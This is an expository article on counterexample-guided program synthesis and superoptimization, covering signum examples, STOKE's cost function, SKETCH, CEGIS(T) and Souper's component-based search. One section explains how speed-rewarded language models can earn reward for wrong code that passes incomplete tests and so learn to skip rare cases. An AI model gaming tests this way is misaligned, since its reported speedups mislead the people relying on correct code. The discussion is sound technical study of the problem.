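# Counterexample-Guided Test Suites in Program Synthesis, Superoptimization and Speed Rewards

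## Why can a program pass every test and still be wrong?

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) builds computer programs automatically. It searches for a program that passes a small set of tests, then uses a checking tool to look for an input on which that program fails. If the tool finds one, CEGIS adds it to the tests and searches again. The method comes from program synthesis, which constructs programs from a formal statement of what they should do. It is also used in superoptimization, the search for the fastest or shortest program that does the same job as a given one. Researchers now also train language models to write faster code, but there they often have to rely on a fixed set of tests instead of a proof that the faster code is correct.

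### One function and three replacements

A *superoptimizer* is a tool that searches for the fastest or shortest program equivalent to an original program, called the *target*. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described the first such tool, which searched for the shortest machine code for small functions. One of them was signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The target was the compiler's version, which took nine instructions. Massalin's tool generated every sequence of instructions from a chosen list, shortest first, until it reached a four-instruction sequence that computes signum without conditional jumps. Each sequence it tried was a *candidate*, a program that a search or a model proposes as a replacement for the target.

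Two more candidates for the signum of a 32-bit integer x, neither of them Massalin's, show how a replacement can fail. The two-step candidate, `(x >> 31) | 1` in C, copies the sign bit of x into all 32 positions and then sets the lowest bit to 1. It returns −1 for every negative number and 1 for everything else, so it is wrong only for zero. The sixteen-bit candidate computes the sign of the lower sixteen bits of x. It is right for every number from −32,768 to 32,767, but it returns −1 for 40,000, because the lower sixteen bits of 40,000 are negative when read as a signed number.

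A *test suite* is a finite set of inputs, each paired with the target's output. Massalin's tests for signum began with −1000, 0 and 456, whose correct outputs are −1, 0 and 1, and went on to every whole number from −1,024 to 1,024. The two-step candidate fails this suite at zero. A wrong candidate that passes every test in a suite, as the sixteen-bit candidate would here, is a *false pass*. If the suite were instead 32 inputs drawn at random from the roughly four billion possible ones, the sixteen-bit candidate would almost certainly fail, because it disagrees with the target on about half of all inputs. The two-step candidate would pass unless zero came up, and the chance of that is below one in a hundred million.

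Tests that run every line of the target can still miss an incorrect program. The inputs −1000, 0 and 456 run every line of signum as a programmer would normally write it, and the sixteen-bit candidate answers all three correctly.

A candidate can be wrong only relative to a *specification*, which defines the allowed inputs and the correct outputs. For signum, the specification might be that x is any 32-bit integer and the result is its sign. If the surrounding code never passes zero to the function, the specification can exclude zero, and the two-step candidate is then correct and useful.

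### Cheap tests and rare faults

Superoptimizers use tests because tests are fast. The earliest version of Massalin's tool used a logical check, which expressed each program's output as a formula over the input bits and compared the formulas. It checked about 40 programs a second, which limited the search to sequences of about three instructions. Running candidates on a few well-chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second, enough to search sequences of twelve instructions in several hours. Massalin found that programs very rarely passed the tests but failed the logical check, so she dropped the logical check and read the surviving programs by hand. She had yet to find an incorrect one. That is a good record, but it depended on hand-picked tests, very short programs and a human reader.

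Twenty-five years later, testing was still much faster than proving. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, measured their superoptimizer, STOKE, at just under 500,000 test runs a second and well below 100 proofs a second.

If a candidate program gives the wrong answer on a fraction f of inputs, one random test misses the fault with probability 1 − f. The probability that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − f)^n. STOKE generates 32 tests for each target by default. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 32 random tests all miss it with probability 0.999^32, or about 97%.

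| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance that 32 random tests all miss | Tests needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.4% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 4.3 billion (the two-step candidate) | over 99.9999% | about 13 billion |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by f. At half a million test runs a second, 13 billion tests take about seven hours, while trying every 32-bit input once would take less than three hours. For a function of one 64-bit number with a single bad input, random testing to the same standard would take about 3.5 million years.

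*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) gives the complementary formula, 1 − (1 − f)^n, for the chance that at least one test reveals a failure. It requires the tests to come from the same mix of inputs that the program meets in ordinary use, because f depends on that mix. For the sixteen-bit candidate, f is about one half if all 32-bit numbers are equally likely, and zero if the program only ever sees numbers below a thousand.

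The formula also applies only to a single program chosen before the tests are drawn. A search breaks that condition because it uses the tests to choose among programs. If a hundred wrong candidates each fail on a tenth of all inputs, independently of one another, the 32 tests have about a 97% chance of rejecting any given one. The chance that at least one of the hundred passes is also about 97%, and the search will report a program that passes. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence of correctness as the search tries more programs against the same tests.

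Hamlet and Taylor found in simulations that dividing the inputs into classes and testing something from each was surprisingly little better than testing at random. Across their variations on an earlier statistical model, random tests were always at least 80% as effective as tests spread over classes. Spreading the tests clearly helped when some classes were small and failures were concentrated in them, because the extra tests then fell where the program was likely to fail. But a tester who could draw such classes would already know roughly where the fault was.

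### Asking a solver for the input

A *verifier* can supply that knowledge. It tries to prove a candidate correct on all allowed inputs, as Massalin's logical comparison did. An *equivalence checker* is a verifier whose specification is that the candidate must give the same outputs as the target. Given signum and the two-step candidate, it either proves that they agree on every input or finds a number on which they differ.

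Many equivalence checkers, including STOKE's, use an *SMT solver* for the hard part. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or bit strings can be made true and, if so, finds values that make it true. For example, if the formula requires a whole number greater than 3 whose square is less than 20, the solver returns 4.

To use such a solver, the checker turns both programs into formulas, which is mostly routine for code without loops. The input x becomes an unknown string of 32 bits, and each instruction becomes an equation that relates the value it produces to the values it reads. The two-step candidate gives two equations: s is x shifted right by 31 places, with the sign bit filling the gaps, and c is s with its lowest bit set to 1. The target gives its own equations, which start from the same x and end in an output t. The checker then adds the condition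 that c and t differ and passes all of this to the solver, which searches for an input on which the two programs differ.

Here the solver finds x = 0, c = 1 and t = 0, so x = 0 is a *counterexample*, an allowed input on which the candidate is wrong. If x = 0 is excluded, no solution remains, which proves that the two programs agree on all other inputs without running either program. STOKE does the same with equations for the processor's registers and memory instead of a single number.

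To answer "yes", the solver has to show that the formula can be true by finding values for all its unknowns, including the input x. Anyone can then run both programs on that x and see that they disagree, without trusting the solver. A "no" is harder to check, because it holds only if the equations describe the processor accurately.

A superoptimizer with an equivalence checker could in principle do without tests. *Souper* (2017), the paper on a superoptimizer of that name, describes the simplest method, which is to try possible replacements in order of increasing cost and accept the first one that passes the checker. At a few dozen checks a second this is very slow, so practical tools run quick tests first and send only the replacements that pass them to the checker.

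Loops make it harder to prove that two programs are equivalent. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out that equivalence over all inputs is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every pair of programs. They add that existing checkers for assembly code, the readable form of machine code, could not handle the programs with branches and loops in their collection. They therefore judged correctness by tests alone and used the results to train a language model.

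### What a false pass does in training

Wei and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly produces outputs, receives a score for each, and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. With a *speed reward*, the score depends on how fast the model's code runs, provided the code first passes a correctness check. The model receives a C program and the compiler's assembly code for it, called the target, and writes new assembly code. The training system assembles this candidate and runs it on tests hidden from the model. A candidate that fails to assemble or fails any test scores zero. A candidate that passes every test scores its speedup, which is the target's running time divided by its own, so code that runs twice as fast scores 2. In this setting the model is called the *policy*, and it generates the candidates, much as enumeration did in Massalin's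 tool.

Suppose the policy writes four versions of signum, and each is tested on 32 random inputs. One version crashes and earns a reward of 0. Another copies the target and earns 1. The correct four-instruction version earns, say, 1.5, and the two-step candidate, which passes the tests but is wrong at zero, earns 2.5. The average is 1.25. A training algorithm that compares each sample with its group's average will make both of the faster versions more likely, but the wrong one is five times as far above the average as the correct four-instruction one. The wrong version is faster because it skips the work that zero requires, and skipping work is one of the easiest ways to speed up a program.

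In an ordinary search, a false pass spoils one result, but in training it changes the policy, which may then omit rare cases from other functions too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding models, states more generally that false passes inflate the reward and reinforce incorrect behaviour. The error does not average out as random noise would, because a fixed suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses.

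The evidence is mixed on whether a model drifts towards such programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small model on short programming problems, with a reward based on the problems' original tests. An audit of the suspected false passes that had earned reward confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Yet false passes did not become more frequent during the 400 training steps, and models without this training already made the same mistakes. However, the reward did not depend on speed, so a wrong program that passed the tests earned no more than a correct one.

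In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a network on an objective that included shortening the estimated running time of assembly code. They checked its output with tests and two verifiers. When they read the results by hand, they found that the network had learned to produce some incorrect programs that passed because of gaps in the tests or bugs in the verifiers' description of the processor.

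The test suite is easy to repair for the two-step candidate. An equivalence checker returns zero as a counterexample, and zero is added to the suite with its correct output. That candidate then gets no reward, and neither does any other candidate that mishandles zero. Exposing the sixteen-bit candidate would take a different input, and a policy rewarded for faster code may produce many more wrong programs that nobody has anticipated. Can we keep adding such inputs until no wrong program passes?

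## How does counterexample-guided synthesis work?

CEGIS does not need a test suite that rejects every wrong program, because it stops as soon as the verifier proves one candidate correct.

### One program for every input

Abate, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesising Programs with Non-trivial Constants*, write the synthesis problem as ∃P ∀x σ(P, x), which means that there is a program P that satisfies the specification σ on every input x. When there is a target, σ(P, x) means that P and the target give the same output on x. A specification can also allow more than one correct output. Their example is rounding x up to a power of two, where the output must be a power of two between x and 2x, inclusive. For x = 4, both 4 and 8 satisfy this.

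Synthesis needs a single program, fixed before the input is known, so the order of "there is" and "for all" matters. Finding a separate program for each input would be easy, because a program that always returns 6 is right for any input whose correct output is 6.

SMT solvers are good at questions about whether something exists. Checking one candidate program is such a question, because the solver only has to determine whether there is an input on which the program is wrong. Synthesis is harder because the solver would have to find a program and also show that it is correct on every input. For inputs of a fixed size, we could replace the "every input" requirement with one copy of the specification per input, but that takes 16 copies for a 4-bit input and about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit input.

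The unknown P is also a function, whereas an ordinary solver expects its unknowns to be numbers or bit strings. In *Synthesizing Programs with Constraint Solvers*, Bodik and Torlak (2012) identify this as one of the main obstacles. Some solvers accept formulas with "for all", and the SMT solver CVC4 has a synthesizer built on that ability. But according to Abate and colleagues, solvers are better at refuting such formulas than at finding values that satisfy them.

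Bodik and Torlak make the problem manageable by restricting first the programs and then the inputs. Suppose the target computes x + x and the candidates are all programs of the form `x << h`, which shifts the bits of x left by h places. The only unknown is then the number h. If we also replace "for all x" with the one input x = 2, where the target returns 4, the solver only has to find an h that turns 2 into 4, and it returns h = 1.

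Some inputs are less informative. At x = 0, the target and every possible shift return 0, so the solver could return any h. Adding x = 3, where the target returns 6, leaves only h = 1. A program found this way is right on the chosen inputs but may be wrong on others. CEGIS uses a verifier to check the others, and when the check fails, the verifier returns an input on which the program is wrong, which is the next input to add.

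### The loop

```
1  T := {one allowed input}
2  repeat until the time limit:
3      P := a candidate that is correct on every input in T
4      if no such P exists: return "no candidate left"
5      c := an allowed input on which P is wrong   (verifier)
6      if the verifier proves that no such c exists: return P, "proved"
7      add c to T
8  return "out of time"
```

There are several ways to carry out line 3. A search can try each program in a list on the inputs in T, much as Massalin's superoptimizer did with its fixed tests. A solver can instead calculate the missing numbers in a template, such as `h` in `x << h`. In both cases, only programs that pass every stored test reach the verifier.

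When the specification is a target program, the tool runs the target on each counterexample c and stores c with the output. For a looser specification, such as the one in the rounding example, it stores only c and checks whether each new candidate meets the specification at c.

Any candidate that reaches line 5 is correct on every input in T. This is the loop's invariant, a property that holds on every pass. Once c is in T, no candidate that is wrong on c, including the one it refuted, can reach line 5. Solar-Lezama (2013), in *Program sketching*, describes this with sets. Let Φᵢ be the set of candidates that are correct on the first i inputs in T. Each new input removes at least the candidate it has just refuted, so the sets keep shrinking. If there are finitely many candidates, the loop must eventually end, although this argument gives no useful bound on how long that takes. Solar-Lezama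 also notes that while the set shrinks, the formula that describes it grows, because every test adds conditions for the solver to satisfy.

The three exits justify different conclusions. If the search ends with no candidate left, then no program in the search space is correct, because each one fails on at least one input in T. This conclusion does not depend on the verifier's ability to prove anything. A correct program may still exist outside the search space.

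What "proved" means depends on the verifier. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, distinguish verifiers that can prove a candidate correct from those that can only look for counterexamples. CEGIS runs with either kind, but with the second kind, line 6 means only that the verifier found no counterexample. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) therefore uses an automated theorem prover for a final check when its counterexample generator finds nothing.

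An "out of time" result does not show whether a correct candidate exists. The counterexamples collected by then are still valid, so a later run can start with them.

### Six candidates and four tests

A small example with 4-bit inputs, 0 to 15, shows each step. The target clears the lowest set bit of x, changing the rightmost 1 in its binary form to 0. The target's output always equals x AND (x − 1). When x is 12, x is 1100 in binary and x − 1 is 1011. AND keeps only the bits that are 1 in both, which gives 1000, or 8. At x = 0, subtracting 1 wraps round to 15, and 0 AND 15 is 0.

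Suppose the search tries six candidates in a fixed order, starting with the program that always returns 0. The operation x XOR 1 flips the last bit of x, and x AND 14 sets the last bit to 0. The test suite starts with the single input x = 1, for which the target returns 0.

| Candidate | Result on the stored tests | Verifier's result | Test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes x = 1 | wrong at x = 3: returns 0 instead of 2 | x = 3, output 2 |
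| x shifted right by one | fails x = 3: returns 1 instead of 2 | no call | none |
| x − 1 | passes x = 1 and 3 | wrong at x = 0: returns 15 instead of 0 | x = 0, output 0 |
| x XOR 1 | fails x = 0: returns 1 instead of 0 | no call | none |
| x AND 14 | passes x = 1, 3 and 0 | wrong at x = 2: returns 2 instead of 0 | x = 2, output 0 |
| x AND (x − 1) | passes x = 1, 3, 0 and 2 | proved | none |

The run takes four verifier calls and ends with four tests. Sending every candidate to the verifier would have taken six calls. A verifier is unnecessary for 4-bit numbers because running a candidate on all 16 inputs is quick. Avoiding verifier calls matters for 32-bit or 64-bit inputs, where a proof is much slower than a few test runs.

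The starting test, x = 1, eliminated no candidates because all six return 0 on it. The test x = 3, a counterexample to the constant program, also eliminated the shift, which has a different fault. The test x = 0, a counterexample to x − 1, also eliminated x XOR 1. Those last two programs are right on every odd number and wrong on every even number, so any counterexample to one also refutes the other.

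The verifier's choice of counterexample affects the length of the run. For the candidate x − 1, it could have returned x = 2, where the candidate gives 1 instead of 0. Both x XOR 1 and x AND 14 also fail at x = 2, so the search would have gone straight to the last candidate and finished with three verifier calls and three tests. The basic loop accepts any counterexample and does not look for the most useful one.

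### SKETCH

CEGIS comes from the SKETCH programming system. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues designed it for people who know roughly how a fast program should work but do not want to work out every detail (*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, 2006). The programmer writes a simple, slow program as the specification and a *sketch*, which is a fast program with holes marked `??`. SKETCH fills the holes with constants so that the two programs behave identically. An earlier system, StreamBit, completed sketches by applying rewrite rules, but only one of its developers could write non-trivial sketches for it.

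One of the paper's examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary number. The specification is a loop that goes through the bits one at a time. A programmer may remember that a shortcut uses an addition, a negation and an AND, but not the constants. The sketch is `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit, and SKETCH fills the two `??` holes with 0 and 1. With a different specification, the same sketch yields an expression that finds the rightmost 1. Solar-Lezama and colleagues use that expression in a program that counts the 1s in a number by repeatedly clearing the rightmost 1 until none are left. Each step performs the same operation as the 4-bit example, but on a longer number.

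To fill the holes, SKETCH translates the sketch and the specification into formulas over single bits. If the input has m bits and the holes have k bits in total, SKETCH must find one k-bit string c that makes the sketch match the specification on all 2^m inputs. It uses two SAT solvers, which are like SMT solvers but handle only true-or-false variables. The filling solver looks for a c that works on every input in the test suite. The checking solver then looks for an input on which the sketch, completed with that c, differs from the specification. The loop starts from one random input. If the filling solver finds no c, the sketch has no correct completion.

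This division makes the filling solver's task easier because the inputs are known. SKETCH can calculate the specification's output on each one in advance, so the formula does not need to include the specification. Solar-Lezama and colleagues conclude that programmers should not rewrite their specifications to help the solver.

SKETCH's largest benchmark was AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in 128-bit blocks over a series of similar rounds. Fast versions replace most of the arithmetic in a round with lookups in precomputed tables. The sketch left four tables blank, each with 256 entries of 32 bits, so SKETCH had to find 32,768 bits. Each input uses only 16 of the 1,024 entries, so one test determines only a small part of the tables.

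| AES sketch, main round | Result |
|---|---|
| Unknown bits | 32,768 |
| Passes through the loop | 655 |
| Time filling the holes | 791 seconds |
| Time checking candidates | 3,942 seconds |
| 50,000 encryptions, SKETCH's version | 21.3 milliseconds |
| 50,000 encryptions, hand-optimized OpenSSL version | 19.7 milliseconds |
| 50,000 encryptions, specification | 19,936 milliseconds |

SKETCH's program was about 8% slower than the version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and more than 900 times faster than the specification. The search took 79 minutes. Checks took about five seconds each for the first 645 candidates but about 50 seconds each for the last ten, even though Solar-Lezama and colleagues switched to a solver that handles hard problems better. This is probably partly because nearly correct tables fail on few inputs, so failures are harder to find, and the final check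 has to show that there are none.

In most of the smaller benchmarks, filling the holes took longer than checking. For a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit number, filling took 1,017 seconds and checking took about two. Which step takes longer depends on the problem, so a faster verifier does not always make the whole loop much faster.

SKETCH works only on programs that always finish and whose inputs have bounded size, so "for all inputs" means all inputs up to that bound. Solar-Lezama and colleagues include a sketch of Karatsuba's method, a fast way to multiply large numbers, which SKETCH completed and checked for 12-bit numbers. The completed method is also correct for longer numbers, but they left it to the programmer to prove that.

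A failed search can also be informative. Bodik and Torlak describe a contest entry in which a student sketched a way to transpose a 4×4 matrix, swapping its rows and columns, with processor instructions that move four numbers at a time. The student guessed that two rounds of these instructions would be enough. SKETCH filled in the details in under five minutes, which had earlier taken the student about half a day by hand. A sketch with only one round had no solution, which proved that one round is not enough.

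Learning from counterexamples is older than SKETCH. Jha and Seshia trace it to Angluin's method for learning simple machines that accept or reject strings, and Solar-Lezama credits Shapiro's work on building and debugging programs from examples. More recently, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses the counterexample-guided loop to construct proof certificates, and *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) adapts it for AI coding agents that repair software. In the coding version, each accepted counterexample also records a known bad repair, which later checks must reject.

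### Ruling out many candidates at once

A single counterexample may remove very few candidates. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a function that must return a negative number when x is below 334,455 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program's form is fixed as "if x < ?, return −1, otherwise return 0", and only the constant is missing. The search tries 0, and the verifier returns x = 0 as a counterexample. The search then tries 1, and the verifier returns x = 1. If this pattern continues, the search tries 334,455 wrong constants before reaching the right one.

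This run could have been much shorter. If the verifier had rejected the first attempt with the counterexample x = 334,454, only constants above that number would have remained, and a search in increasing order would have found the solution on its next attempt. But an ordinary verifier is not designed to favor that counterexample, and the loop has no way to make it do so.

Abate and colleagues' remedy is CEGIS(T), where T stands for a *theory*, a branch of mathematics such as linear arithmetic that has specialized solvers. (This T is unrelated to the test suite T in the pseudocode.) When the verifier refutes a candidate that contains constants, CEGIS(T) replaces the constants with unknowns and gives the resulting *skeleton* to a theory solver, which looks for constants that would make the skeleton correct on all inputs.

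If such constants exist, the theory solver returns them and the search ends. If none exist, it returns a constraint that excludes every candidate with that skeleton, whatever its constants. CEGIS(T) adds this constraint to the specification and also keeps the ordinary counterexample.

In the example, suppose the search first tries the program that always returns 0, whose skeleton is "always return v". The value v would have to be negative for inputs below 334,455 and 0 for the others. No number is both, so CEGIS(T) excludes every program that returns a constant. The next candidate might be "if x < 100, return −3, otherwise return 1". It is wrong, but the theory solver finds that replacing its three constants with 334,455, −1 and 0 makes it correct. The search therefore needs only two candidates, even though neither is close to the right answer.

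The theory solver's question still contains "there is" followed by "for all", but it is easier than the original because the unknowns are a few numbers instead of a whole program. Abate and colleagues tried two ways to answer it. One is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable from a set of linear inequalities. For example, it derives a ≤ b from a ≤ x and x ≤ b. CEGIS(T) uses it to remove x from the statement "there is an input x on which this skeleton is wrong". This leaves a condition on the constants alone, and any constants that do not meet it give a correct program.

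The other way is to use an SMT solver that accepts "for all" in formulas. This covers more kinds of arithmetic but can be slow, so Abate and colleagues set a limit of two seconds. If the solver doesn't answer in time, CEGIS(T) uses the ordinary counterexample, as plain CEGIS would. To avoid some of these timeouts, the 2023 version also runs narrower checks, such as whether any constant smaller than the one just tried would work. If none would, it excludes that part of the range.

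The gain depends on which solver does this work. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Abate, David and colleagues, 2018) compared several tools on 80 problems with a limit of 600 seconds each. The tools received no template for the solution, so they had to find any constants themselves.

| Tool | Problems solved, of 80 | Of the 48 loop-invariant problems |
|---|---|---|
| CEGIS(T) with an SMT solver | 56 | 33 |
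| Plain CEGIS | 35 | 16 |
| CEGIS(T) with Fourier–Motzkin elimination | 33 | 16 |
| CVC4 | 30 | 6 |

A *loop invariant* is a statement that stays true every time a loop repeats, and a proof about the loop often needs one with a particular large constant. For a loop that counts up to just past 100,000, the invariant might be x < 100,002. These problems account for most of CEGIS(T)'s improvement over plain CEGIS when it uses an SMT solver. With Fourier–Motzkin elimination, CEGIS(T) solved two fewer problems than plain CEGIS. CVC4 did best on problems that needed long programs with many comparisons and no unusual constants. It solved all seven, while CEGIS(T) solved three at most. CVC4 was also faster on the problems it could solve, averaging 1.3 seconds against 34 for CEGIS(T) with an SMT solver. The set of problems was limited, so the results may not carry over to others.

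*Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* uses counterexamples in a similar way, turning each one into a constraint on the syntax of later candidates. These constraints can speed up a search considerably, but they are less widely applicable than tests. We can run a stored test on any program, including one written by a language model. A constraint such as "no program that always returns a constant" is useful only to a search that builds its candidates from known forms. To apply it to other code, we would first have to work out whether that code is the excluded form written differently.

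## How do STOKE and Souper use counterexamples?

When STOKE's equivalence checker rejects a candidate, STOKE turns the counterexample into a new test, and every later candidate has to match the target on it. Souper also uses a solver to reject wrong candidates, but its developers describe a different response to a failed check and later replaced much of the search. STOKE edits x86-64 instructions, the machine code of most desktop and server processors, while Souper works inside the LLVM compiler, on the intermediate form between the source language and machine code.

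### STOKE's cost function

Schkufza and colleagues treat superoptimization as a search for the candidate with the lowest cost:

cost = correctness term + performance term

The correctness term is zero when the candidate is equivalent to the target and positive otherwise. The performance term estimates running time by adding up the average time that each of the candidate's instructions takes. (The printed formula subtracts the candidate's total from the target's, which would make slow code cheap, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

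STOKE keeps one candidate of at most 50 instructions and proposes random changes to it. A change can replace an operation or one of the values it works on, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by d, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−0.1d), which is 37% for a rise of 10 and about 1 in 22,000 for a rise of 100. Accepting some changes that raise the cost lets the search move on from a candidate that no single edit improves. This kind of search is called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling.

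The checker is too slow to run on the very large number of candidates the search has to try, so its verdict can't serve as the correctness term, even though that would be the simplest choice. A score of 0 for a proof and 1 for a failure also wouldn't guide the search toward a correct program, because a random jumble of instructions and a program with one wrong bit would both score 1.

STOKE instead runs each candidate on its tests and counts the bits that differ from the target's in the registers and memory locations that later code will read. In the signum example, the sixteen-bit candidate returns −1 for 40,000, where the target returns 1. In 32-bit binary, −1 is thirty-two 1s and 1 is thirty-one 0s followed by a 1, so the candidate gets 31 bits wrong. It fails about half of 32 random tests and gets around 500 bits wrong in total. The two-step candidate is wrong only at zero, where it returns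 1 instead of 0 and so gets one bit wrong.

The score also includes a penalty of one point for each invalid memory access or arithmetic exception during the run, and two points for each read from an undefined location.

Counting bits only in the correct register was too strict, because a candidate could compute the right value, leave it in the wrong register and get no credit. STOKE therefore looks for the closest match in any register of the same size and adds a penalty of 3 if it is the wrong register. Schkufza and colleagues compared both scores on Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in cryptography. In the time the lenient score took to reach zero, the strict one did only slightly better than random search.

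STOKE creates its tests by running the target on inputs, which it draws at random unless the user restricts them. For each input, it records the starting registers, the memory the target reads and the final results. If the target uses an input as a memory address, the user has to supply a range of legal addresses. The user's restrictions are therefore part of the specification, and a careless range would leave some allowed inputs out of the tests.

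### When a candidate passes every test

STOKE calls the equivalence checker only when the test score is zero, so the correctness term has three possible outcomes:

| Result for the candidate | Correctness term |
|---|---|
| Fails at least one test | The number of wrong bits, plus penalties |
| Passes every test, and the checker proves it equivalent | 0 |
| Passes every test, but the checker finds a counterexample | 1, and the counterexample becomes a new test |

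STOKE can do just under 500,000 test runs a second but well below 100 proofs a second, so one proof takes as long as at least 5,000 test runs. At these rates, in the 30 minutes it allows for each phase of its search, STOKE could run about 28 million candidates through all 32 default tests, but it could check fewer than 180,000 with the solver.

By the same figures, a new test adds 2 microseconds for every candidate that STOKE runs on it, and saves more than 10 milliseconds each time it rejects a candidate that would otherwise have gone to the checker. The test therefore saves time overall if it rejects one such candidate in every 5,000 that STOKE runs on it.

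STOKE does not need to run all the tests on most candidates. It draws the random number for its accept-or-reject decision before running any tests, which fixes the highest cost it will accept. If the current cost is 20 and the random number is 0.5, the limit is about 27. The sixteen-bit candidate's first wrong answer would add 31, so STOKE would stop there, usually after one or two tests. On Montgomery multiplication, stopping early almost tripled the number of candidates STOKE could evaluate per second, to a peak of more than 50,000.

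The search has two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and uses only the correctness term, to look for a correct program that works differently from the target. The optimization phase starts from a program known to be correct and uses both terms. In this phase, a fast wrong program can have a lower total cost than a correct one. Schkufza and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a wrong shortcut may be only a few edits away from a fast, correct program. The final program must still have a correctness term of zero.

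On Montgomery multiplication, STOKE turned 116 lines of unoptimized code into 11 instructions that ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's code at its highest standard optimization setting. The gcc version built a large product from four multiplications, while STOKE's used a single instruction that does the whole multiplication.

### A cost function that changes during the search

Each new test changes the cost of every candidate that gets it wrong, including the one the search currently holds. Suppose the tests for signum do not include zero, and the search holds a candidate that is wrong only at zero, where it returns −1. The candidate passes the tests but the checker rejects it, so its correctness term is 1. Once zero is added to the suite, the same candidate has 32 wrong bits and a correctness term of 32. Changes to the candidate that would have raised its total cost before may now lower it.

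The two-step candidate's score hardly changes. Its correctness term is 1 before the new test, because the checker rejects it, and 1 afterwards, because one bit is wrong at zero. The new test lets STOKE reject the candidate faster, without a proof attempt, but does not steer the search away from it. A test's effect on the search depends on how many bits a candidate gets wrong, which may have little to do with how much the mistake matters to a user.

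Changing the costs also affects MCMC's guarantee that, given enough time, the search will visit lower-cost candidates more often than higher-cost ones, in fixed proportions set by their costs. That guarantee assumes that the costs stay the same. Schkufza and colleagues acknowledge that adding tests in effect changes the search space, but they say this causes little trouble because STOKE needs few failed proofs to build a suite that reliably predicts whether a candidate is correct. They call the number "quite low" in their 2012 paper but give no count, either for single benchmarks or overall.

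Thirty-two random tests will usually miss a fault that affects one input in a thousand. If few proofs failed, then either STOKE's random edits rarely produce programs with such rare faults, or a handful of counterexamples expose most of the ones they do produce. Both are plausible for short code without loops, which is all that STOKE handles. Without the number of failed proofs, we cannot tell which explanation is right, or how far the claim would extend to longer programs.

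### When the bit count misleads the search

STOKE's score fails on some simple problems, such as rounding a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in its binary form, so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong per test. Over 32 tests, it scores at most 32, while a program that returned random 32-bit numbers would score about 512. The score makes the constant program look almost correct, although it does none of the necessary work.

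A partly finished correct program can score much worse than one that returns 0. The usual method for rounding up to the next power of two turns every bit below the leading 1 into a 1 and then adds 1. For the 8-bit input 37, the value before the final addition is 63, or 00111111, and the correct answer is 64, or 01000000. These two values differ in seven bits, while 0 and 64 differ in only one. A search that follows the score would move away from a program that needs only one more instruction.

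Counterexamples do not help here because the constant program fails the tests, so STOKE never sends it to the checker that would produce one. More tests would not help either, because each would add at most one wrong bit to the constant program's score and several to the unfinished program's. The score would still steer the search toward the constant program.

STOKE's synthesis phase failed on three of its 25 benchmarks from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of tricks for manipulating bits. Schkufza and colleagues explain all three failures this way. In one of these benchmarks, which swaps two groups of bits within a number, the misleading program was close to one that returns its input unchanged. The optimization phase still produced code that ran about as fast as the compilers' versions, because it started from the target instead of building a correct program from nothing.

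### Finding a program by its line numbers

*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, which takes one integer value in a program, together with the instructions that compute it, and looks for a way to compute the same value with less work. Souper also uses facts from the surrounding code. Suppose the target computes whether a equals x and differs from y, but runs only when x is less than y. Then a cannot equal both x and y, so Souper can drop the second comparison. Such facts limit the allowed inputs, so an input that violates them is not a counterexample.

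Souper's original synthesis method comes from *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011). The paper's tool, Brahma, takes a specification and a list of components, such as "subtract one" or "AND", and uses an SMT solver to arrange them into a program. It can use each component at most once.

The method describes the arrangement of components with numbers. In the earlier problem of clearing the lowest set bit of x, the two components are "subtract one" and "AND". The input x is place 0, and the program's two lines are places 1 and 2. Five unknown numbers can describe any program made from these components. Two give each component's line, and three give the places the components read from, one for the subtraction and two for the AND. The correct program puts the subtraction on line 1, reading from place 0, and the AND on line 2, reading from places 1 and 0.

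The solver also needs rules that exclude nonsense. Two components cannot be on the same line, and a component can read only from an earlier place. Exactly six programs satisfy these rules:

| Line 1 | Line 2, the result | Result for x = 1 (target: 0) | Result for x = 2 (target: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = x AND x | t − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| t = x AND x | x − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| t = x − 1 | x AND x | 1 | 2 |
| t = x − 1 | t AND t | 0 | 1 |
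| t = x − 1 | t AND x | 0 | 0 |
| t = x − 1 | x AND t | 0 | 0 |

Brahma gives the solver the rules, the meaning of each component and the current test inputs, instead of going through such a list. It asks for line numbers that work on all of those inputs. Each input has its own copy of the intermediate values, such as t, but all the copies share the same line numbers. The size of the formula grows with the square of the number of components, while the number of possible programs grows exponentially.

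Suppose the only test input is x = 1. Five of the six programs pass, and the solver may return any of them. If it returns the first one, Brahma fixes those line numbers and uses the solver to search for an input on which this program breaks the specification. The solver might return x = 2. Brahma then adds 2 to its stored inputs, and only the last two programs, which are both correct, can satisfy the next query.

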